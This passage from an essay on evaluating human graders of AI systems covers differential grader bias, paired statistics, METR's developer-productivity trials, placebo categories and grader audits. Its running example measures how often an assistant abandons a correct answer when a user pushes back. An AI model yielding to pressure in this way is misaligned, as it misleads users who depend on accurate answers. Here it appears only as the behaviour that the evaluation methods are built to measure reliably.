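If the ratings and the key measure the same behaviour, the true difference between A and B cancels, leaving the differential bias plus noise. On this reading, the graders exaggerated B's improvement by 10 points, more than half the improvement they reported.

The simplest way to calculate the uncertainty treats the four percentages as independent. Each contributes a variance of p(1 − p)/400, so the standard error is

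√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.22 × 0.78 + 0.38 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 400] ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −19 to −1. This barely excludes zero, and a company might reasonably hesitate to accuse its graders of bias on the strength of it.

But the percentages are not independent. The graders and the script scored the same conversations, so if the sample happened to contain many replies in which B plainly gave in, both of B's percentages would be high. Subtraction removes this shared luck, while the formula above counts it twice. A paired calculation uses the difference between the two records for each conversation. Suppose they line up as follows:

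| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Graders and key: gave in | 136 | 80 |
| Graders only | 24 | 8 |
| Key only | 16 | 40 |
| Neither | 224 | 272 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

Each conversation scores +1 if only the graders recorded a failure, −1 if only the key did, and 0 if they agree. The average is +2 points for A and −8 for B, so the gap is still −10. For each assistant, the variance of the average is the share of conversations in dispute minus the square of the average, divided by 400:

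A: (0.10 − 0.02²) / 400

B: (0.12 − 0.08²) / 400

Together these give a standard error of about 2.3 points and an interval from −14.5 to −5.5. The interval is half as wide as before because the two records disagree about only 88 of the 800 conversations.

The scores are also paired by question, because A and B answered the same 400 questions. The best calculation subtracts A's score from B's on each question and bases the standard error on the spread of the 400 differences. This accounts for the fact that some questions may confuse the graders whichever assistant is replying.

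Subtraction does not show what kind of mistake the graders made. For that, investigators can treat the key as correct and work out the graders' error rates separately for each assistant:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Held firm, but graders said it gave in (false positives) | 24 of 248 (9.7%) | 8 of 280 (2.9%) |
| Gave in, but graders said it held firm (false negatives) | 16 of 152 (10.5%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) |

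The graders missed a third of the conversations in which B gave in, compared with about a tenth for A. They also wrongly flagged A more often than B. Putting these rates into Crayton's formula gives the same errors as before, +2 and −8 points, but the company can now read the 40 conversations to find out, for example, whether B gives in so politely that people don't notice. Separate error rates can also reveal mistakes that subtraction hides. If graders wrongly flagged 30 of an assistant's conversations and missed 30 others, its overall percentage would still be correct because the errors would cancel out.

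Another option is to regress the rating on the metric and the version:

rating = a + k × metric + g × version + noise

The metric is 1 if the key recorded a failure and 0 otherwise, and the version is 0 for A and 1 for B. The coefficient g is the difference between graders' ratings of the two assistants when the key gave the same result. In the example, k is about 0.72 and g is about −0.12, so for the same key result, graders were about 12 percentage points less likely to say that B had given in than that A had.

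This is larger than the 10-point gap because subtraction assumes that ratings rise one for one with the metric, while regression estimates how much they rise. The difference matters when graders are careless but fair, like those in the earlier example who misjudged one conversation in ten for either assistant. Their errors shrank a true difference of 30 points to 24, so subtraction wrongly gives 6 points of bias. Regression gives k = 0.8 and g = 0, correctly showing no bias.

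If the metric is a noisy measure of the behaviour, regression will underestimate k, and part of the real difference between the assistants will end up in g, where it looks like bias. So regression is most useful when the metric is accurate and measures nearly the same thing as the rating.

This approach does not require a metric for every category. If graders exaggerated B's improvement in the one category the company can check, the company has some reason to doubt their ratings of B's tone as well. How much reason depends on whether the same bias affects both categories. A grader who likes B in general will probably favour it in both, but one who misunderstood the rubric's definition of giving in may still rate tone accurately.

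### Developers and the clock

Self-reports are the most common evidence on whether AI makes programmers more productive, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). METR, the evaluation organisation, compared such reports with recorded times in early 2025. Its study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for that task.

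Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had forecast that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were also wrong. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

These developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long and which would be short. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Yet they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. An investigator who had checked only the correlation would have found their estimates quite trustworthy, which is why all three of the analyses above compare errors between systems instead of relying on a correlation.

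Investigators also cannot correct self-reports by discounting them by a fixed amount, because self-reports can be too low. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which developers completed a self-contained exercise 56% faster with the tool but estimated the gain at about 35%.

The developers in METR's study reported their own working times, so the measure involved some judgement. The researchers checked these times against screen recordings. On the same subset of tasks, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the reported times, so misreporting is unlikely to explain the result. The choice of analysis had a larger effect. A simple ratio of average times gave a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The 19% figure comes from a regression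 that adjusts for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI.

The slowdown occurred among people who knew their projects extremely well and used older tools such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it is weak evidence about current models. The gap between belief and measurement still matters here.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and ran into trouble. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many developers no longer wanted to take part because they might have to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put others off. The 57 who did take part completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the raw results alongside the earlier one:

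| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another did none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

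Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

The timing had also become unreliable. Some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Clock time is objective, but someone still has to decide which task each minute belongs to. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

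Between February and April 2026, METR returned to self-reports and surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median answers for the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even when they are not worth much. For instance, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon without making the project much better.

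METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic or too pessimistic, or their work may have been different. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### How judgement gets back in

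Someone has to choose what a judgement-free metric measures, so the difference between speed and value is a problem for any such metric. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), but anyone using lines of code as the metric would have seen a hint of higher productivity on the same tasks that took longer with AI. *Evolving with AI* (2026) uses the number of characters typed as a proxy for productivity. That count is objective, but whether more typing means more useful work is a matter of opinion. It rose by 587 a month among developers who used AI and by 75 among those who did not.

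Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, show how an early measure can diverge from a later one. They studied 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. AI coding assistants and agents increased coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. With agents, this was partly because code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. Measuring only coding activity would have overestimated the effect on finished software.

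For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance. The paper's list of threats to such studies includes outcome measures that cover only some of the ways AI could affect what a decision-maker cares about. The company's answer key is one such measure, because it covers only disputes about facts, and users may also press an assistant to endorse a bad plan or take their side in a quarrel. B could be 8 points firmer about facts and no firmer about anything else.

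Even where the metric applies, the choice of cases matters. The company used questions with one undisputed answer because a script can score them, but those may also be the questions where an assistant can most easily hold firm. Similarly, the tasks developers were willing to do by hand were not a fair sample of their work.

Finally, somebody has to write the answer key. In GroundEval, software drafts the scoring rules after watching an agent at work, and a person corrects them. If the agent never needed to look in a certain place during that run, the draft will not require looking there, and the reviewer has to notice the omission. The rules can also settle questions on which reasonable people might disagree. In one test, the question was whether an employee called Patty could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The key's answer was no, because Patty's role had no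 access to the meeting transcripts. The agent answered yes, partly because Patty had attended a meeting with both colleagues. Flynt counts this as confusing attendance with permission. That is correct if "could have known" means "had permission to read the record", but in ordinary speech it might also cover what Patty could have heard from someone in the room.

Setting the rule for a metric takes judgement, but this is less worrying than a grader's judgement about each reply. People set the rule once, ideally before they see any results, and then apply it to every system. Others can inspect and dispute it.

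Scoring against an answer key can still produce more errors for one system than for another. Suppose the company's script counts the correct answer as abandoned whenever it is missing from the reply. System A usually repeats the answer when a user objects, while system B sometimes writes only "I stand by what I said". The script would record those replies as failures, although B had held firm. This could explain some of the 40 conversations in which B gave in according to the key but not the graders, and in those the graders would be right.

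## The case for placebo categories

A placebo category does not require a true score, so it can reveal a bias that every grader shares, even where nobody could write an answer key. If the same suitcase weighs two kilos more on one bathroom scale than on another, at least one scale is wrong, whatever the suitcase actually weighs. Similarly, the company in the invented example does not need to know how many of the first answers a fair reader would call dismissive, because those answers are the same for both versions.

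### From the laboratory to economics

Laboratory scientists routinely include tests whose results they already know. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for drugs against biofilm, a protective layer that makes bacteria harder to kill. The researchers put candidate drugs in some wells on a plate, put an antibiotic that completely prevents biofilm in others, and left others untreated. Biofilm should grow in the untreated wells (the negative control) but not in the antibiotic wells (the positive control). If either control gives the wrong result, the results for the candidate drugs are in doubt.

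Controls sometimes show an effect where researchers expect none. In a study of brain stimulation that Hunter and colleagues discuss, one group received no stimulation, and the researchers expected no change in its motor learning. Some members of the group still showed a significant change in response accuracy. Similar changes in the stimulated groups were therefore weak evidence that stimulation worked.

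Both of these examples vary the treatment. Researchers can also keep the treatment and measure a second outcome that it should not affect. Hunter and colleagues use a hypothetical trial of coffee, in which caffeine might raise blood pressure but should not make anyone more flexible. If the caffeinated group became more flexible than the decaffeinated group, the researchers should suspect a fault in the trial.

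Epidemiologists need this kind of check because they often cannot decide who receives a treatment. For example, older people vaccinated against flu may die less often in the flu season partly because they were healthier to begin with. Jackson and colleagues looked at deaths outside the flu season, which the vaccine should not affect, and found that healthier people were more likely to have been vaccinated. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised the laboratory term "negative control" for such checks in epidemiology. *Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to measurement errors, the kind that graders make.

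Political scientists and economists call the same idea a placebo test. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, searched seven leading political science journals and found no article that mentioned the term before 2009, but more than 50 that did in 2021. Economists adopted it at about the same time. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, could not establish who invented it.

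One of the examples that Eggers and colleagues discuss is a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of Russian television in Ukraine. Areas with better reception of Russian news voted more heavily for pro-Russian parties in 2014. The news might have persuaded people, but reception might also have been better in places that already favoured Russia. Peisakhin and Rozenas tested the second explanation in several ways:

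- They replaced the outcome. Broadcasts could not have changed the share of Russian speakers in an area, so reception should not predict it once the analysis has allowed for things like distance from Russia.
- They replaced the treatment. Reception of Russian sports channels should not affect votes, and it did not predict them.
- They replaced the population. People with satellite television did not rely on the local signal, and among them its quality was unrelated to support for Russia.

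A placebo category is a test that replaces the outcome. The graders, systems and conversations stay the same, and only the question on the rating form changes.

### Two conditions and a diagram

A placebo outcome has to meet two conditions, which Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, take from Lipsitch and colleagues:

1. **No effect.** The treatment does not affect the placebo outcome, directly or indirectly.
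2. **Shared error.** The sources of bias that affect the target outcome also affect the placebo outcome.

Núñez and Matthews use a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to explain why these conditions matter. In the diagram, A stands for the treatment, not assistant A. An asterisk marks what people record rather than what is true.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the study of statins and diabetes | In the company's evaluation |
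|---|---|---|---|
| A | Treatment | Starting statins | Which version the conversation came from |
| Y | True target outcome | Having diabetes | Giving in to pressure |
| Y* | Recorded target outcome | A diagnosis of diabetes | The "gave in" rating |
| W | True placebo outcome | Having a peptic ulcer | A dismissive first answer |
| W* | Recorded placebo outcome | A diagnosis of an ulcer | The "dismissive" rating |
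| U | Shared causes of error | How readily people see a doctor | Graders' opinion of the version |

The treatment can affect the recorded target outcome in two ways. It can change the true outcome (A → Y → Y*), which is the effect investigators want to measure. It can also influence the causes of error (A → U → Y*), as when graders who know that a reply came from the new version judge it more kindly. The recorded difference combines both effects.

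Because no arrow runs from A to W, the treatment can affect the recorded placebo outcome only through the causes of error (A → U → W*). If W* differs between the versions by more than chance, the graders' errors must differ too.

The arrow between A and U can also point the other way. In the flu example, people's health influences who gets vaccinated, so U affects both the treatment and the outcomes. Epidemiologists call this confounding, and it was the main concern of Lipsitch and colleagues. The company does not have this problem, since both versions answered the same 400 questions. It is concerned that knowing the version changes the graders' opinions. The test works in either case because U still connects A with W*.

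If the treatment does affect the placebo outcome, a difference in W* may be real, and investigators will mistake it for bias. If the placebo outcome does not share the target's sources of error, W* will look the same for both versions however biased the target ratings are. The second mistake is more dangerous because investigators will take the lack of a difference as a sign that the target ratings are unbiased.

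### Good and poor choices in medicine

The study of statins and diabetes used peptic ulcers as its placebo outcome. Statins should not cause ulcers, but people who see their doctors more often might receive more diagnoses of both ulcers and diabetes. Núñez and Matthews think ulcers are a good choice for diabetes that causes symptoms, since patients with either condition go to a doctor because they feel ill. Ulcers are less suitable for diabetes without symptoms, which doctors often find by screening people who are overweight or have a family history of it. A study that counts every diagnosis of diabetes includes both kinds, so ulcers can reveal only part of the bias.

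Another study compared people with kidney disease and high potassium who stopped taking mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, which can raise potassium, with those who continued. Those who continued had more recurrences of high potassium. They probably also had more blood tests, and high potassium rarely causes symptoms unless it is extreme, so more testing would find more cases. The investigators chose bone fractures as the placebo outcome, which was a poor choice because people with a broken bone usually need emergency care, whether or not their doctor has been monitoring their blood. Equal fracture rates in the two groups therefore could not show whether extra testing had an effect. Núñez and Matthews suggest another laboratory result instead, such as cholesterol or a liver test, which the same appointments would probably include.

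Fractures are a good placebo outcome in other studies. If the treatment does not affect fractures, Núñez and Matthews recommend using major fractures from accidents in a study of major strokes, because both send people straight to hospital. The right placebo outcome depends on how people detect the target.

One solution, used in studies of covid-19 vaccines, is to measure the target outcome before the treatment can have worked. Antibodies take time to form, so investigators have compared covid-19 infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people during the first two weeks after vaccination. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a study of US veterans in which Dickerman and colleagues used the first 10 days. An early difference in infections suggests that the groups already differed, or that one group was more likely to be tested. The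 shared-error condition is easy to defend here because people detect the disease the same way before and after the vaccine takes effect.

Influenza is another reasonable placebo outcome for covid-19 vaccines, because it causes similar symptoms and doctors may test for both diseases at the same appointment. High blood pressure is a poor placebo outcome, because people don't have their blood pressure measured for the same reasons they get tested for covid-19.

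Timing can also guarantee the no-effect condition. In studies of air pollution, deaths on the day before the pollution are a safe placebo outcome because pollution cannot cause earlier deaths. Placebo outcomes that come after the treatment need more justification. Eggers and colleagues cite research on whether the US ban on assault weapons affected murders in nearby parts of Mexico. The researchers used suicides and accidental deaths as placebo outcomes, but a change in the supply of guns could in principle affect those too.

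### Designing a placebo category for an AI evaluation

Investigators using the method for AI should start with the bias they suspect, because a category can only test for biases that affect it. The company's graders knew which version they were reading, so the obvious suspicion is that they favoured the new one. The company should also say which way it expects the bias to run. Papers often omit such details even where the method is well established. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 medical papers with negative controls, of which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias and only 4.3% explained why the negative control should share it.

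The next step is to list possible categories and compare them with the two conditions. The company might consider these:

| Category | Can A and B really differ? | Would a preference for B affect the rating? |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer was dismissive | No, the text is identical | Yes, because "dismissive" leaves room for opinion |
| The first answer was in English | No, the text is identical | Hardly, because there is nothing to interpret |
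| The user's objection was rude | Not if both versions receive the same objections | Perhaps not, because it concerns the user |
| The reply was polite | Yes | Yes |

Politeness fails the no-effect condition, since B may really be more polite. The language of the first answer meets that condition but fails the other condition. Even a grader who strongly favours B will not mark an English sentence as French, so equal ratings would prove little. The user's rudeness is doubtful because a grader who likes B may not think better of the people who argue with it. The dismissiveness of the first answer is the best of the four because it concerns the assistant's manner and requires interpretation, as "gave in to pressure" does.

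Medical researchers have to argue from earlier evidence that a drug does not affect the placebo outcome, which is difficult when the drug is new. AI researchers can often design the study so that the treatment cannot affect it. The company's stored first answer is like covid-19 infections in the days after vaccination, because in both the treatment has not yet had a chance to work.

This guarantee has a drawback, because identical text removes any bias that comes from the text itself. If graders reward bullet points and B uses more of them in its replies, the "gave in" ratings may be biased while ratings of the first answers, which have the same formatting, show no difference. Graders' opinions of the version or of the later reply can still affect their ratings of the first answer, but a liking for one style of text may not. To test for that kind of bias, the company would need a placebo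 category about the replies themselves.

A judgement-free metric can help check such a category. Suppose the company adds some questions that no user disputes, and an answer key shows that both versions answered all of them correctly. The company could then ask graders whether each reply was factually correct. The replies differ in style but not in correctness, so a difference in the ratings could reflect a preference for confident or well-formatted prose. For the first answers, a script only needs to confirm that the text matches character for character and that the rating software displays it the same way for both versions, since a line cut off in A's window would create a real difference.

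The same graders should rate the placebo and target categories, on the same form and scale. If different people rated the placebo, or the same people rated it a week later, it might not share the target's errors. Graders should not know which category is the placebo, since they might take special care over it. No grader should see both conversations that begin with a particular question, because someone who remembers calling one answer dismissive may repeat the rating to be consistent, and so hide the bias. Varying the order of the two rating questions also makes sense, because order can change the answers.

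The company should decide how to analyse the results before it sees them. Bots and colleagues recommend stating in advance what will count as no difference. The company might decide, for example, that a gap of up to 3 points is too small to matter. It should also name the placebo category in advance. Otherwise, investigators with ten rated categories could wait for the results and then choose one that showed no difference as the placebo. Eggers and colleagues warn of a similar trick, in which researchers decide afterwards which of several analyses was the main one and which was the placebo.

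Dreber and colleagues found signs that economists have been selective about the placebo tests they publish. When no effect exists, about 5% of tests should be statistically significant by chance, and about 2.5% should be significant in the same direction as the main result. In 377 papers from 11 leading journals, the average shares were 3.1% and 1.3%. These shares are suspiciously low, especially since some of the research designs must have been flawed and should have failed more often than chance. A company that hopes to announce an improvement has a similar reason to leave out a placebo result that casts doubt on it.

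The last step is to repeat the target analysis on the placebo category, changing nothing else. If the company compares percentages for "gave in", it should compare percentages for "dismissive" too.

### What happened to the first answers

Graders called the first answer dismissive in 25% of A's conversations and 16% of B's, a difference of −9 points. The standard error is

√[(0.25 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 400] ≈ 0.028

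or 2.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −14.6 to −3.4. The p-value is about 0.0015. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of how access to AI affects people, sets a strict threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. The company's result would pass even that.

A paired calculation would be more precise if the graders picked out many of the same answers under both versions. For instance, if all 64 answers they called dismissive in B's conversations were among the 100 in A's, the standard error would be only 1.4 points.

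So chance is an unlikely explanation, and the text can't explain the difference because it was the same. The graders judged A's first answers more harshly for some other reason, perhaps expectation or a halo effect. They knew which version they were reading and may have assumed that the old one would be worse. Or they may have seen A give in to the user in its reply, formed a poor opinion of it, and then marked down the first answer as well.

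These explanations have different implications for the target category. Graders who expected A to be dismissive probably also expected it to give in, which would make the "gave in" ratings unfair. A halo could arise even if graders judged every reply correctly, because A does give in more often, according to the answer key, and this alone could lower graders' opinion of its first answers. In the diagram, this would add an arrow from Y to U, and a real difference in the target would produce a false difference in the placebo. The company would know that its graders' judgements in one category affect their ratings in another, but not that their "gave in" ratings were wrong.

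The company can look for a halo in the ratings it already has. Suppose that graders called the first answer dismissive in 55% of the conversations in which they said the assistant gave in, and in 5% of the others. For A, this makes

0.55 × 160 + 0.05 × 240 = 100

and for B

0.55 × 88 + 0.05 × 312 = 64

These are the totals in the example. The version made no difference once graders had decided whether the assistant gave in, and a halo could account for the entire 9-point gap. But it could do so only because the graders saw an 18-point gap in how often the assistant gave in. With the answer key's 8-point gap, the same halo would produce a difference of only 4 points. The result would still cast some doubt on the graders' ratings of the replies.

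If the raters instead called 25% of A's first answers dismissive and 16% of B's, regardless of how they rated the reply, expectation would be the more likely explanation.

Such patterns are suggestive at best, because two ratings can go together for good reasons. A curt first answer might make a later surrender look more abject, for example. Research on essay marking has documented halo effects for decades, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures them in language-model graders by looking for leftover patterns in the scores that a statistical model of grading does not explain. An experiment would be more direct. The company could ask new graders to rate the first answers separately, before anyone has seen a reply:

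| What the graders see | Version named | Version hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | Expectation can affect ratings | Only chance can create a difference |
| Whole conversation | Expectation and halo can affect ratings | Halo can, and so can expectation if graders recognise the style |

If the gap stays near 9 points when graders see only the first answer and the name of the version, expectation is enough to explain it. If the gap disappears, the reply must have contributed to it. The company can then show other graders the whole conversation without the name. A gap among them would suggest a halo, or that graders recognised A by its style. Expectation and a halo could each explain part of the gap, in which case hiding the reply and hiding the name would each reduce it.

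*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a similar design to test language models for halo effects. The model rates one quality of an asset, either with no other information or after reading a good or bad description of an unrelated quality. Any shift in the rating towards that description is a halo effect.

Blinding should reduce the effect of expectation, but it cannot prevent a halo, because the graders still read the reply. To reduce a halo, the company could have one group of graders rate the first answers and another rate the replies.

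### Four possible results

Target and placebo ratings can each differ between the systems or not, which gives four combinations:

| Target ratings | Placebo ratings | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Differ | Do not differ | The difference in the target is more likely to be real |
| Differ | Differ | Bias may explain some or all of the difference in the target |
| Do not differ | Differ | Bias may be hiding a real difference |
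| Do not differ | Do not differ | There is no sign of a difference or of bias |

The first row is the result that investigators usually hope for. It is only as convincing as the argument that the two categories share their errors, and it also depends on the precision of the estimates. Andrew Gelman's blog (2018) describes a common mistake, in which researchers find a significant main effect and a non-significant placebo effect and conclude that there is no problem. With a standard error of 2.8 points, a target difference of 6 points is significant and a placebo difference of 5 points is not. The two differences are almost the same size, so the non-significant placebo result is not reassuring.

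The company's result belongs in the second row. Graders rated A worse than B in both categories, so the same bias could have exaggerated B's improvement in firmness. The improvement may still be real, but the company can't estimate it by subtracting 9 points from 18, because the bias may be larger in one category than in the other. If graders had instead called B's first answers more dismissive and still rated B as firmer, a shared bias would have worked against the main result, and the real improvement might be larger than the measured one. Dreber and colleagues note that economists sometimes treat a placebo effect in the opposite direction as support for their findings.

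In the third row, investigators without a placebo category might have concluded that nothing had changed. Suppose B is less firm than A, but graders like B and overlook some of its failures. The target ratings could come out equal, and only the placebo category would give the company a reason to look again. A more innocent possibility is that the bias affects only the placebo category. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls: concepts and caveats*, stress that a biased placebo result does not prove that the main comparison is biased, or the reverse.

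The fourth row is the easiest to over-interpret. Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out. Careless graders who mark conversations almost at random will also produce this result, because they will find little difference in either category, however much the systems differ. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls can be poor at detecting errors that shrink a difference, and that positive controls may work better. For the company, this would mean including some conversations in which the assistant plainly gave in and checking that the graders noticed.

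### Related work on AI

Medicine and the social sciences have long used placebo tests, but no published evaluation in which people grade AI behaviour appears to have used a placebo category, under this or any other name. Nobody knows how often real graders would fail such a test, or how well a category like "dismissive first answer" would share the target category's errors.

Several studies of AI use related ideas. In *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* (2024), crowd workers talked to all the competing chatbots in random order, plus one that the organisers knew gave bad responses. Workers who could not tell it from the others failed the quality check. This is a positive control, which tests whether graders notice a real difference, while a placebo category tests whether they report a difference that does not exist.

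In research on how people use computers, "placebo" usually refers to a sham system. Participants in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) expected to perform better when they wrongly believed that AI was helping them, but their ratings after the task showed no significant difference from the condition without supposed AI. A placebo category differs from a sham system because it replaces the outcome rather than the treatment.

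The closest precedent may be *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), in which three graduate students compared pairs of answers that had the same main text and differed only in an added cue, such as an appeal to authority. The identical text serves the same purpose as the company's stored first answers. But the students rated the quality of the answers, and their form had no second category for checking whether those ratings could be trusted.

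Morabito and colleagues could also have added a placebo category to their experiment on descriptions of models. For instance, every participant could have read the same welcome message and rated how intelligent it sounded. If people who had read the flattering description rated the message higher, the difference could not have come from anything the model did for them.

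## The case for auditing graders and rubrics directly

The placebo category warned the company that something was wrong without showing it what to fix. Graders called A's first answers dismissive 9 points more often than B's identical ones, but that total does not identify who was responsible. Suppose two graders had divided the conversations between them at random:

| | A's first answer "dismissive" | B's first answer "dismissive" |
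|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 32 of 200 (16%) | 32 of 200 (16%) |
| Grader 2 | 68 of 200 (34%) | 32 of 200 (16%) |
| Both | 100 of 400 (25%) | 64 of 400 (16%) |

Grader 2 produced the entire gap, so the company could retrain or replace that person, have someone else rate the same 400 conversations, and keep the rest of its data. If each grader had instead marked 25% of A's answers and 16% of B's, replacing one of them would achieve little. The company would do better to look for a cause they shared, such as the version names on their screens or the word "dismissive" in the rubric.

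The main argument for auditing graders and rubrics directly is that it lets investigators repair the faulty part of an evaluation and keep the rest. A low kappa, a gap between the ratings and a metric, or a failed placebo test can give investigators a reason to distrust an evaluation, but human ratings are expensive and most of them may be sound. Auditors test each grader and each criterion separately to find the fault.

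### Testing the graders

Five tests cover most of the faults that individual graders can have:

| Test | What the auditor does | What to calculate | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer items | Mixes in items whose correct rating the auditor already knows | Each grader's false-positive and false-negative rates | Inattention, or a misunderstanding of the rubric |
| Repeated items | Shows a grader the same item again later | How often the rating changes, and by how much | Noise, or drifting standards |
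| Identical pairs | Puts the same response on both sides of a comparison | Share of "no difference" answers, or the split between left and right | Inattention, or a preference for one position |
| Fixed content | Shows the same content under different labels or in different styles | Difference between the average ratings | Expectation, or a preference for a style |
| Independent adjudication | Has a new reviewer rate a sample, then resolves the disagreements | Share of the original ratings overturned | Mistakes on ordinary items |

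The company could create known-answer items by writing some replies in which the assistant plainly abandons a correct answer and others in which it plainly does not. METR instead used real examples when it resubmitted human-written patches for review alongside AI-written ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of known-answer items should equal the square root of the number of ratings a person provides. A grader who rates 400 conversations would get 20 such items.

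Twenty items are enough to catch a grader who isn't reading, but not to measure accuracy closely. If a grader gets 18 of them right, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%. An auditor also cannot detect differential bias from a single accuracy figure, and needs enough items from each version to compare the grader's error rates for A and B.

The items must have clear answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) explains that careful people may disagree about a controversial item, so a "wrong" answer to it is not a sign of low effort. But a grader can do well on clear cases and still be unreliable on borderline ones, where bias can affect ratings most.

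Having graders score the same items twice lets an auditor compare each grader with themselves, which could help a manager decide whom to retrain. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and four students scored the same set of answers twice, about 10 weeks apart. The study measured self-agreement with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The instructor's self-agreement was 0.82, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.88. The least consistent student's interval ran from 0.46 to 0.68, while the two most consistent students had intervals from 0.67 to just over 0.80.

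Comparing self-agreement with agreement between graders can also help explain a low kappa. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again, with at least 12 other items in between and the two responses in reverse order. For similarity of meaning, people gave the same rating in 19 of 24 repeats and never moved by more than one point. Yet Krippendorff's alpha between different people was only 0.33. This suggests that they understood "similar in meaning" differently, a problem that a clearer definition might fix but more careful reading would not. This is only weak evidence, because there were just 24 repeats and some people may have remembered their first rating.

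The same study included identical pairs, and its graders gave them the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements and one point less in the other two, so they were clearly reading the pairs. If the form requires graders to choose a winner, identical pairs can also reveal a preference for one side of the screen. Graders with no such preference will usually pick the left-hand reply between 40 and 60 times in 100 choices. Once investigators know about a preference, they can neutralise it by randomising the order of the replies.

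Graders are unlikely to report such a preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that did not exist.

Wu's own experiment suggests that an auditor can learn little about whether a rating is sound from the grader's written justification, even a sensible one. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed in only 9% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 people never noticed. This does not show that their original choices were arbitrary, because the page showed only one response,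 people had little reason to suspect a trick, and some explanations fitted the response they had really chosen.

Fixed-content tests measure bias most directly. The company could show each of 200 replies to two graders, telling one grader that the reply came from A and the other that it came from B. If graders recorded "gave in" for 35% of the replies under A's name and 27% under B's, the label alone would account for the 8-point difference. This test needs no answer key. It also works on the target category, so the company does not have to argue that two categories share the same errors, as it does with a placebo category.

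Results from experiments with authorship labels vary a lot. *The human-authorship halo* found a large effect in its literary-style experiment. The labels attributed one passage to GPT-4 and the other to the author Raymond Queneau, so Queneau's fame might have explained the effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a bias of similar size.

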